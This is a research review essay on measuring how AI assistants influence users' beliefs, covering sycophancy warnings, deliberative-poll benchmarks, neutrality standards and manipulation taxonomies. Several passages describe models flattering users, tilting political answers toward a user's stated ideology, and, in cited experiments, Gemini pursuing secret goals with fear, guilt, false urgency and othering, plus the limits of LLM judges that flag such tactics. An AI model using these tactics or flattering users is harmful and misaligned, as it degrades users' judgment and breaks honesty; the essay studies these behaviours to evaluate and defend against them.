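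The 18% figure includes complaints about bias as well as opposition to persuasion. The other 82% wouldn't necessarily accept being influenced, and only 12 people clearly wanted an influential AI. The answers averaged 40 words, and nobody had asked about influence directly, so they show what came to mind first.

Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49% of respondents. It can conflict with the wish not to be influenced, since an AI that tells the truth to someone who is wrong will usually influence them. In conversations from the same project, one user asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and considered the accurate replies propaganda. If he were asked whether he endorsed changes to his own beliefs, he might reject an accurate assistant and endorse a misleading one.

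### Do people resist influence once they know about it?

Asking users whether they endorse a change on reflection is useful only if they can change their minds when they learn what an assistant was doing. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning helps. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and the third also said that this harms relationships and well-being.

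Saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust it less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably change how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends:

| Change compared with no label, in standard deviations | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
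| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence. The evidence that warnings don't reduce its influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effects on people's belief that they were in the right were nearly as large as those on perceived objectivity, and the 95% intervals for this belief extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so they can't rule out a reduction of that size. The result for making amends is firmer, at least for the strongest warning label, where the interval excludes any improvement above 0.09.

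The labels were also vague. They said the chatbot "may" flatter people, but the researchers had instructed it to take the user's side. Participants learned this only after answering the final questions. If the researchers had then asked the same questions again, they would have measured something much closer to endorsement on reflection.

More specific disclosure seems to work better, at least for political persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group learned only that they were talking to an AI. Another learned which policy position the chatbot had to promote, read its full instructions, and saw a banner throughout the chat saying it was trying to change their opinion. Disclosing this aim reduced persuasion. But Costello and colleagues found no clear reduction in an AI's effect when they told people it would try to talk them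 out of a conspiracy theory.

Resistance is not always a good sign either, because people who know that a speaker wants to persuade them may discount sound evidence along with spin. The disclosure in the political experiment also said that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinion. The evaluator therefore still has to ask which beliefs people would keep after checking the evidence.

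People can notice influence without objecting to it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants felt more influenced by an AI that tailored its advice to their personal context, but did not rate it worse. Noticing the influence did not appear to help them resist it.

The timing of the disclosure may matter too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing some participants that an AI was manipulating them significantly reduced the AI's effect on their beliefs. After the researchers told everyone about the AI's real incentive at the end, participants who had seen the earlier disclosures still rated its advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than the others did. An evaluator who discloses the incentive only at the end may therefore record more approval than one who also points out the manipulation as it happens.

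### Asking again after disclosure

A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes close to the procedure described above. Participants picked a book and then chose between keeping it and taking a $1 bonus. The researchers then explained the experiment's purpose, revealed which books were sponsored, and let participants make that choice again. Offering money is a better test than simply asking participants whether they stand by their choice, because they have to give up a dollar to keep the book.

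Among participants shown the sponsored books through search placement, the share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points after the disclosure, which is not statistically significant. This result concerns search, so it does not show how many people would stand by a choice made after talking to a persuasive chatbot.

It also measures only whether people wanted the book. A shopper might keep a novel she expects to enjoy and still resent how the shop steered her toward it. The researchers would have had to ask her about that, and ask again a month later to learn whether she felt the same after reading the book.

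## Comparing AI influence with the effects of public deliberation

A shopper's own approval may be enough to judge a book recommendation, but opinions about a congestion charge affect everyone in the city. Evaluators also have no established correct answer about whether the charge is fair. They could instead choose a way of changing minds that people on both sides accept as legitimate, and check whether an assistant changes minds in the same direction.

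### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study and discuss it. Organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. They follow roughly the same steps each time:

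1. Draw a random sample of the public and ask for their opinions on specific proposals.
2. Give them a briefing with the case for and against each proposal, after people with opposing views have checked it for balance.
3. Randomly assign them to small groups, where they discuss the proposals with a moderator.
4. Let the groups put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. Ask the original questions again, in confidence.

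Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals in groups of about 13. On 26 of the proposals, many Democrats and Republicans began at opposite extremes. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of these, according to *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary by CDDRL, a Stanford research centre.

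The Deliberative Democracy Lab claims that changes in opinion after deliberation "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use these changes as a standard for judging AI influence. They argue that people can accept the deliberative process without first agreeing which way opinions should move. Participants also hear facts and objections they would otherwise miss, and plausibly change their minds for reasons they recognise as good.

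That last claim is the hardest to establish. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 6,232 statements from an online deliberation among Americans. Groups whose statements were half a point more supportive of a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 2, moved about 0.8 points further toward supporting it on a scale from 0 to 10. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions, which suggests that reasons mattered. But the rating counted "examples or anecdotes" as justification, and the study was observational, so some participants may simply have gone along with their group.

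### Testing six models against earlier polls

DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls:

| Deliberative poll | US participants | Proposals used |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits (2019) | 523 | 9 |
| Climate and energy (2021) | 962 | 12 |
| Voting and elections (2022) | 582 | 8 |
| How chatbots should behave (2023) | 393 | 36 |

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking with the model. Three-quarters discussed the topic, and the rest chatted about travel. The travel group was especially useful because more than half of the proposals concerned chatbots, and talking to a chatbot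 about anything might change a person's views on how chatbots should behave.

The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. In the policy conversations, they instructed the models only not to reveal which model they were. Participants could edit a suggested opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 on chatbots. These averages ignore the direction of change, so they include changes caused by careless answering.

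Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed, was 0.02 for the US policy proposals and 0.01 for those about chatbots. In the travel group, the p-values were 0.46 and 0.26. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issues produced the resemblance. That is probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large, which would have made a similar association harder to detect.

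The p-values do not measure the strength of the association, and the paper gives the size of the correlation only in charts. If the 29 US policy proposals count as independent observations, a p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. But three of them concern ranked-choice voting in local, state and congressional elections, and opinions on those probably move together. If opinions on all proposals within a topic moved together, there would effectively be only six observations, and the same p-value would require a correlation of about 0.88. Random error in both sets of averages makes the measured correlation lower than the true one.

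### What the correlation leaves out

Even a perfect correlation allows large differences. Suppose a city holds a deliberative poll on four transport proposals, and two assistants then discuss them with other residents. The figures are average changes in support on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
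| Free buses | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Wider roads | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Cheaper parking | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correlation with the poll | | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance from the poll | | 0.35 | 1.0 |

Assistant A shifts people's support for each proposal half as far as deliberation did. Assistant B does the same but also adds a point of support to every proposal, so its users come to favour wider roads and cheaper parking, which deliberators turned against. An ordinary correlation ignores anything added equally to every proposal, so an evaluator should also report the average distance between the assistant's shifts and those from deliberation, and how often their directions match.

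Averages also don't show whether people moved closer together. Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls but rose after the AI conversations, by 0.11 points on US policy and 0.10 on chatbots. The distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points after deliberation but hardly changed after AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

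The evidence that AI spreads opinions out is weaker than these figures suggest, because the rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Narrowing is also an unreliable sign of deliberation. In the full international version of the 2023 chatbot poll, Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of opinions fell by a median of 9.3% among deliberators, but also by 5.8% among people who only answered the questions twice. In a similar poll from 2022, deliberation increased the variance on 28 of 71 questions.

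Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AI conversations may fail to narrow opinions because models tell users what they want to hear, although they did not test this. The explanation is plausible, since *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models shift their political answers toward the ideology a user states. Replacing one side's preferred terms with the other's, without changing the question, reversed the side that models supported in 16.9% of cases for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. But if flattery had pushed Democrats and Republicans toward their own parties' positions, the distance between the parties should have grown, and it did not noticeably grow.

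Goyal and colleagues measure what they call opinion mixing by ranking participants from most opposed to most supportive before and after the discussion, then calculating how well the two rankings agree. If an assistant only strengthened the views people already had, opinions would spread out but the ranking would stay the same. If people were reconsidering, some former supporters would end up below former opponents. Deliberation reordered people more than simply answering the questions twice did on 97% of questions in the 2022 poll and 93% in the 2023 poll. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so someone could run the same check on the AI conversations.

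The six models had similar effects on opinions. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants nevertheless rated the models differently, finding DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable and scoring GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. The similarity in influence is only mildly reassuring, because an average of about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so a model would have had to be very unusual for the difference to show.

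### Same direction, different reasons

A positive correlation is evidence that assistants don't generally push people away from the conclusions they reach after hearing both sides, since that would make the correlation zero or negative. But an assistant could raise support for ranked-choice voting by inventing a study, while deliberators came to support it more after questioning experts. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Hewitt et al.) acknowledges that models may move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and recommends using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and of how fairly a model presents different viewpoints.

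An assistant's political lean could also produce a positive correlation. CDDRL reports that deliberators in America in One Room moved left on average in every issue area except the economy. On those other issues, an assistant that pushed everyone left would seem to match deliberation. This may not explain the present result, because DeliberationBench uses only taxes and benefits from that poll, but it could affect a future version that covered immigration or health care. An evaluator can check for this by scoring a hypothetical assistant that moves every user one point to the left. If real assistants score no higher, their scores are little evidence of whether they inform people.

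### Value judgments in the deliberative standard

Anyone who uses this benchmark has to trust the people who prepared the briefings. Organisers ask opponents to check the briefings, but someone still chooses which arguments and experts to include, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do so without a point of view. Stanford ran the poll on chatbots in collaboration with Meta, which makes chatbots and so has an interest in the subject. That does not show that the briefing was slanted, but an evaluator should at least ask what part Meta played.

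The standard also assumes that good opinions come from free discussion among equals. Hewitt and colleagues trace this idea to Western liberal democracy and note that communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share it. All their data come from the United States, so they limit their conclusions to Americans.

Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon. They also have to assume that a different random sample would have changed its mind in much the same way. Even the same people may change their minds again. CDDRL reports that most participants in America in One Room had largely returned to their earlier policy views by late 2020. It adds that they had gone back to a polarised election campaign, so the reversal does not prove that their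 views after the weekend were worse. But an evaluator who treats those views as the standard is choosing them over the views the same people held in late 2020.

A model could do worse on the benchmark because it was better informed than the deliberators. If a new trial shows that a congestion charge in a similar city failed to reduce traffic, an assistant that describes the trial will lower support for the charge, while an older deliberative poll may have raised it. Hewitt and colleagues agree that penalising such a model would be a mistake. They propose investigating each large difference, with particular suspicion when it benefits the company that made the model.

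For similar reasons, they warn developers not to train models to match the polls. They say a perfect correlation is not the goal, but they consider one near or below zero a cause for concern. They would like developers to report results for each new model, using simulated users for routine checks and recruiting people when the simulated results are unusual. This would save money, but the simulation would have to reproduce the spreading of opinions as well as the average changes, or it could miss the main difference found in the human experiment.

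### Neutrality as a rival standard

Instead of comparing an assistant's influence with deliberation, an evaluator could require the assistant to be politically neutral, but would then have to decide what has to be neutral. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought that the three could not all be achieved together and that neutrality of effect was impossible. Using neutrality of effect to measure AI influence would also repeat the mistake of treating raw influence as harm, because an accurate account of a policy can help one side more than the other.

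Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality is unattainable in any form. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Evaluators cannot fully predict the consequences of an answer or observe the intentions behind it. Training data and human feedback introduce further biases. But Fisher and colleagues think neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it:

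| Approach | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | The chosen facts may still hint at a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer may still sway people |
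| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and both sides alike | It ignores relevant personal circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own bias | It may reinforce what users already think |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many differently biased systems compete | People may use only the one they agree with |

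Two of these approaches contradict each other, since an assistant cannot give everyone the same answer and also mirror each user's bias. Reflective neutrality is particularly unsuitable as a safety standard because it would allow an assistant to give people with opposing views different accounts of the same issue, which *Framing the Narrative* warns about. Reasonable pluralism comes closest to a deliberative briefing, but it can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

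In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and Luo (2026) judge an answer's neutrality by whether people on both sides of an issue approve of it, which avoids having to define a neutral point. They collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants on 20 issues. On every issue, some answers won high approval from both sides, even though the sides strongly disagreed about the issue. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not.

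Balanced approval is quicker to update than a deliberative poll, because raters can judge a new answer without spending a weekend discussing the issue. It is also harder to win by flattery than one user's approval, because flattering one side is likely to annoy the other. But it measures how people judge an answer, not how the answer changes their beliefs. Drivers and cyclists might both approve of an assistant's summary of the congestion charge, and support for the charge might rise by 12 points among those who read it. If support fell when residents debated the same charge, an evaluator should find out what the residents heard that the summary left out without either group of raters noticing.

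## Counting manipulative tactics in what the system says

An evaluator can also read the conversation to see how the assistant tried to influence users, without measuring what they believe or approve of. If an assistant tries to rush a saver by falsely telling her that a fund closes to new investors tonight, the evaluator records the lie even if she ignores it. This method is practical before a model's release because it doesn't require surveying users. However, the evaluator needs a list of what counts as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what belongs on it.

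### Hidden influence, faulty states and indifference

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each one reveals some cases and leaves others in the dark. His example is an AI health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells her she should be ashamed of a meal she ordered.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses as a decision-maker. The assistant's remark is open, so it may not qualify. But Klenk points out that anyone using this definition has to specify what must be hidden, which could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism the message relies on, or how the message was produced. On the last reading, any AI-written message that didn't disclose its origin would be manipulative. An auditor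 who adopts this definition would look for undisclosed goals, sponsors and uses of personal data.

The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Shame over one pizza is probably faulty in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists similar tactics someone might try after reasons fail, including guilt and emotions that make an option seem more appropriate than it is. An auditor would have to check the assistant's claims, and the feelings it encourages, against the facts. The auditor would also have to look for pressure, such as repeated nagging, because Noggle notes in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that some clear cases of manipulation involve pressure rather than trickery.

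Klenk prefers a third criterion, indifference. On this view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see the reasons for and against. The remark about the meal would be manipulative if the assistant had learned to say whatever reduces takeaway orders. An auditor may not be able to tell that from a transcript alone, so they would also want to know what the developer rewarded in training.

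Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation requires intention, and Noggle's requires at least an attempt, which makes both hard to apply to AI. A model can come to flatter its users without anyone having planned it, and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model intends anything. An auditor who had to prove intention would often have to clear such a model. Klenk's criterion is close to steering because it covers influence that is indifferent to reasons, even if nobody planned to trick the user.

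### From a definition to a list

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need to establish intention by defining manipulative outputs instead of manipulative agents. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, want or do, works by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making.

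They also proposed the distinction between process harm and outcome harm that Akbulut and colleagues use. In their account, rational persuasion does no harm in the process but can still lead to a harmful outcome. For instance, an assistant might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. They also expect that preventing harm in the process itself will prevent many bad outcomes, since manipulated people are less able to choose well.

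Their taxonomy groups the features of AI systems that can make them persuasive into six mechanisms, ranked by how likely each is to harm the process:

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Simulating emotions, using a human name | Intermediate |
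| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, decoy options, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views or personality | Lower |

El-Sayed and colleagues call the ranking inexact and use it only to decide which mechanisms to tackle first. That caution is sensible, because two of the hardest cases for the other measures involve mechanisms in the middle of the table. The man with the supplement was flattered, and the answer that opened with a fund's past returns used selective emphasis.

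### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured some of the tactics on this list. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100, for example by rating a policy, dividing money between a safe fund and a risky one, or saying which of two supplements they preferred. About a third then read slanted information cards. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a secret goal, such as promoting the risky fund. For half of this second group, the researchers told the model to pursue its goal with particular manipulative tactics, a condition they call explicit steering. For the other half, in the non-explicit steering condition, they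 gave the model the goal without mentioning tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

Afterwards, participants gave their position again and had chances to act on it. They could sign a petition, donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, invest a bonus in their chosen funds, or trade a bonus for a trial of a supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers told participants at the end.

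Akbulut and colleagues report two kinds of result. Propensity is the share of the model's responses that contain at least one of eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means turning the user against another group or unfairly blaming it
- creating doubt about the user's sources of information
- creating doubt about the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
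- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Efficacy is how far the model changed beliefs and behaviour compared with the cards.

A second language model, the judge, labelled the tactics. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples already labelled by outside experts. On a harder set it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time, but this set contained no obviously innocent responses, so the figure exaggerates the problem. In a small sample of hard cases, experts' labels agreed with the judge's only slightly more than chance would produce (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and with laypeople's no more than chance would (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge identifies the tactics more consistently than laypeople do, but agreement of 0.15 seems weak support for that.

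The researchers had checked the judge only on conversations about public policy, so they counted tactics only in those. The judge flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, guilt and othering were the most common tactics.

Users read several responses, so their chance of seeing at least one tactic is higher than the rate of 8.8% per response. If tactics occurred at random, 37% of conversations with five responses would contain at least one. Under explicit steering, 84% would. The true shares are probably lower, since tactics are likely to cluster in the same conversations.

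The comparison group in the main study only read cards, so a separate set of simulated conversations was used to measure how often the judge flags a model that isn't trying to persuade anyone. The judge flagged 1.9% of responses when the model's job was only to help a simulated user decide, 22.3% when the model had a goal to promote, and 64.5% when the researchers also told it to use tactics. The judge therefore seems to raise few false alarms about neutral answers, though it may raise more about honest, one-sided arguments.

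### Results by subject and country

The table shows two outcomes as percentages calculated from the study's counts. People "changed sides" if they initially opposed the position that the cards or model promoted and then crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were initially neutral or in agreement "became much surer" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

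| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became much surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became much surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became much surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In policy and finance, the model was more persuasive than the cards, whether or not it was told to use tactics. In health, when the model was given only a goal, significantly fewer people became much surer of their view than with the cards. Fewer also changed sides, though that difference could be due to chance.

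Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards for health topics made its conversations dull by keeping it close to the information in its instructions. Participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other subjects. When given only a goal, it scored 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

The cards also explain part of the pattern, because the ranking of subjects depends partly on what the comparison group read. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and the finance cards were weak. Measured against the cards, the model was most effective at making people surer of their views in finance, even though a smaller share of its users became much surer in finance than in either of the other subjects.

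Effects on behaviour were smaller. Between 39% and 40% of people who talked to the model about policy signed a petition supporting its side, compared with 34% of those who read cards. In finance, 60% to 62% invested their bonus, compared with 52% of card readers. In health, the researchers detected no effect on either behaviour they measured.

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed in five of the 12 comparisons in the paper's table. Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, even though fewer of them had become much surer of those views.

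Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings about manipulation in one country may not apply in another. That may well be true, but these comparisons are weak evidence for it because they pool all participants in each country, apparently including those who only read cards. Indian participants might be more willing to sign a petition regardless of who argued for it. The policies and funds also varied between countries. A better test would compare the model's effect with that of the cards within each country, and then compare those differences across countries.

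### Why more tactics did not reliably mean more persuasion

The model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often in the policy conversations when told to, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%. That difference is not statistically significant, and a 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from about −3 to 9 percentage points. The extra tactics may therefore have had no effect or a moderate one.

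The instruction did seem to help in finance, where it made more people much surer of their view, and in health, where it improved both outcomes. But nobody counted tactics in those conversations, so the finding that the frequency of tactics does not consistently predict success comes only from the policy conversations. That finding challenges El-Sayed and colleagues' expectation that removing manipulative tactics will prevent many bad outcomes.

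Akbulut and colleagues also found that people changed their beliefs less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on the user's sources. These are exploratory correlations, with no correction for the number of tests, and they don't show causation. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt because the user was already resisting.

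A model can also persuade people without using any tactic on the list. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and a model with a goal can choose which facts to mention. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their taxonomy, but it isn't one of the eight tactics. The eight also leave out flattery and inventing evidence, so a judge using this list might pass the assistant that forged a court record.

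Four earlier or invented cases show what each count misses:

| What the assistant does | Listed tactics | Belief change |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely tells a saver that the fund closes tonight, and she ignores it | 1 | 0 points |
| Gives accurate figures about the fund but opens with past returns | 0 | 20 points |
| Flatters the man who believes in the supplement | 0 | 0 points |
| Proves a theorem to a doubtful student | 0 | 65 points |

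An evaluator who counts tactics will catch only the lie about the deadline. If she counts effects instead, she will miss that lie, because it failed, and give the worst score to the proof. She won't catch the flattery with either count, and even with both she can't tell the slanted answer about the fund from good teaching. For that, she still needs to test what the assistant left out or how much its choice of emphasis mattered.

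Adding cherry-picking to the list would help only a little if the judge sees just the transcript. For example, to notice that an answer omits the charge for selling a fund early, the judge has to know that the charge exists.

### When the danger is real

The list also contains value judgments. For example, a patient taking simvastatin might ask whether she can drink grapefruit juice, and the assistant might warn her that the combination can cause serious muscle damage. The warning is frightening but true. If she were taking pravastatin, which has no important interaction with the juice, the same warning would frighten her needlessly.

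Akbulut and colleagues allow for this in their definition of an appeal to fear, which covers only dangers that the model exaggerates or makes up. Some of their other definitions lack such a limit. Their definition of an appeal to guilt doesn't require the guilt to be undeserved, so it could cover an assistant that tells a man his drink-driving endangers his children. Despite its name, "false urgency" includes pressing someone to act by stressing that time is short, which a good assistant should do for a user with chest pain. An assistant that warns the man with the supplement not to trust the seller's website is also creating doubt about his sources.

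Some of these may be accidents of wording, but they raise a real disagreement. One person may think an assistant should never try to make users feel guilty, while another thinks guilt is sometimes the right response to the facts. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning can take account of emotion, so an evaluator who counts every emotional appeal as manipulation is using a narrower view of reason than theirs.

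The judge could take context into account by checking whether the danger is real, whether the response describes its size fairly, and whether the danger matters to the user's decision, rather than whether the response is frightening. The warning about simvastatin would then pass, but the same warning about pravastatin would not.

This is a good reply, but it loses much of the advantage of counting tactics. The judge now needs to know which drugs interact with grapefruit juice, so the evaluation again depends on an answer key. For a disputed danger, such as the effect of immigration on wages, the judge also has to decide how much alarm the evidence justifies, and judges with different politics are likely to disagree. An evaluator could report two figures, one for all appeals to fear and one for those that judges consider exaggerated. If 20% of responses appeal to fear and judges consider a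 quarter of those exaggerated, the result lies between 5% and 20%, depending on how far readers trust the judges.

### Showing the tactics to users

Labels could also help users during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, tests an interface called DISARM that points out manipulation in a chat. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for everyday advice from an assistant built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which secretly pursued a goal harmful to them. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When a user clicked on a reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work and revealed the hidden goal.

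People without the interface moved 15.3 points toward the assistant's goal on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). People who saw the labels also trusted the assistant's intentions much less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs.

Users with the interface challenged the assistant's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They were about six times as likely to dispute its arguments, and in 40.5% of messages they went along with the conversation. Users who went along more often also tended to move further toward the assistant's goal, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

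The labels were unusually reliable because they came from the assistant's own plans. Before each reply, the assistant planned which tactic and which hidden goal to use, if any, and DISARM displayed the plan. A manipulative assistant in ordinary use would not supply such a plan. When two researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them (0.01 to 0.11). DeepMind's judge did far better on clear examples, but nobody has shown that labels of that quality would protect users as well as labels taken from the assistant's plans.

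The interface revealed the assistant's goal as well as its tactics, so the experiment can't show how much naming the tactics contributed. It also had no group with an honest assistant. The labels may have helped people recognise bad arguments, or they may have made people distrust anything with a warning attached. Researchers could test this by attaching the same labels to sound advice. For example, a patient taking simvastatin would be at risk if she ignored a warning about grapefruit juice because the interface had labelled it as emotional pressure.

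## Accurate influence that weakens the user's own judgment

An assistant could avoid every tactic on such a list, tell its users nothing false, make their beliefs more accurate, and still leave them less able to judge for themselves. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about every suspicious news photograph she sees. The assistant is almost always right, so she stops checking for odd shadows and missing sources herself. A year later she has fewer false beliefs about the news, but she is worse at telling real photographs from fakes on her own.

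By the definitions used so far, the assistant informed her, because it gave her evidence about each picture and she usually ended up believing the truth. But she has also become worse at judging pictures when the assistant is unavailable or mistaken. The argument for a third category, beside informing and steering, is that an accuracy score misses this harm because it covers only the pictures she asked about.

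The argument against a separate category is that the existing labels already cover most cases. Choosing facts to push a conclusion is steering, even if the conclusion is true. Giving sound arguments to someone who didn't ask for them is still informing, though it may be rude. A category for anything that lets people think less would be too broad, because it would include calculators, encyclopaedias and family doctors.

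A conversation can inform a user about one question and still make her worse at judging the next, so these objections are correct that weakened judgment is not an alternative to informing. This is a reason to measure it separately, as a change in what a person can do rather than in what she believes. An evaluator also has to determine how the weakening happens. An assistant might select which true facts to mention, supply more of them than anyone can check, argue for things nobody asked about, or do the user's reasoning for her.

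### True facts, selected to persuade

Selective truth, also called paltering, uses true statements to create a false impression. The same method can also lead someone to a true conclusion. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who supports abortion rights, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view. She thinks they would mislead him, so she doesn't mention them.

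Breakey uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader sincerely believes that her conclusion is true and justified, but deliberately leaves out a true fact because the listener might take it as evidence against that conclusion. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that this wrongs the listener, who presumably wants to decide based on all the evidence he would consider relevant. The manipulation also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", because it works only if the listener doesn't know about it.

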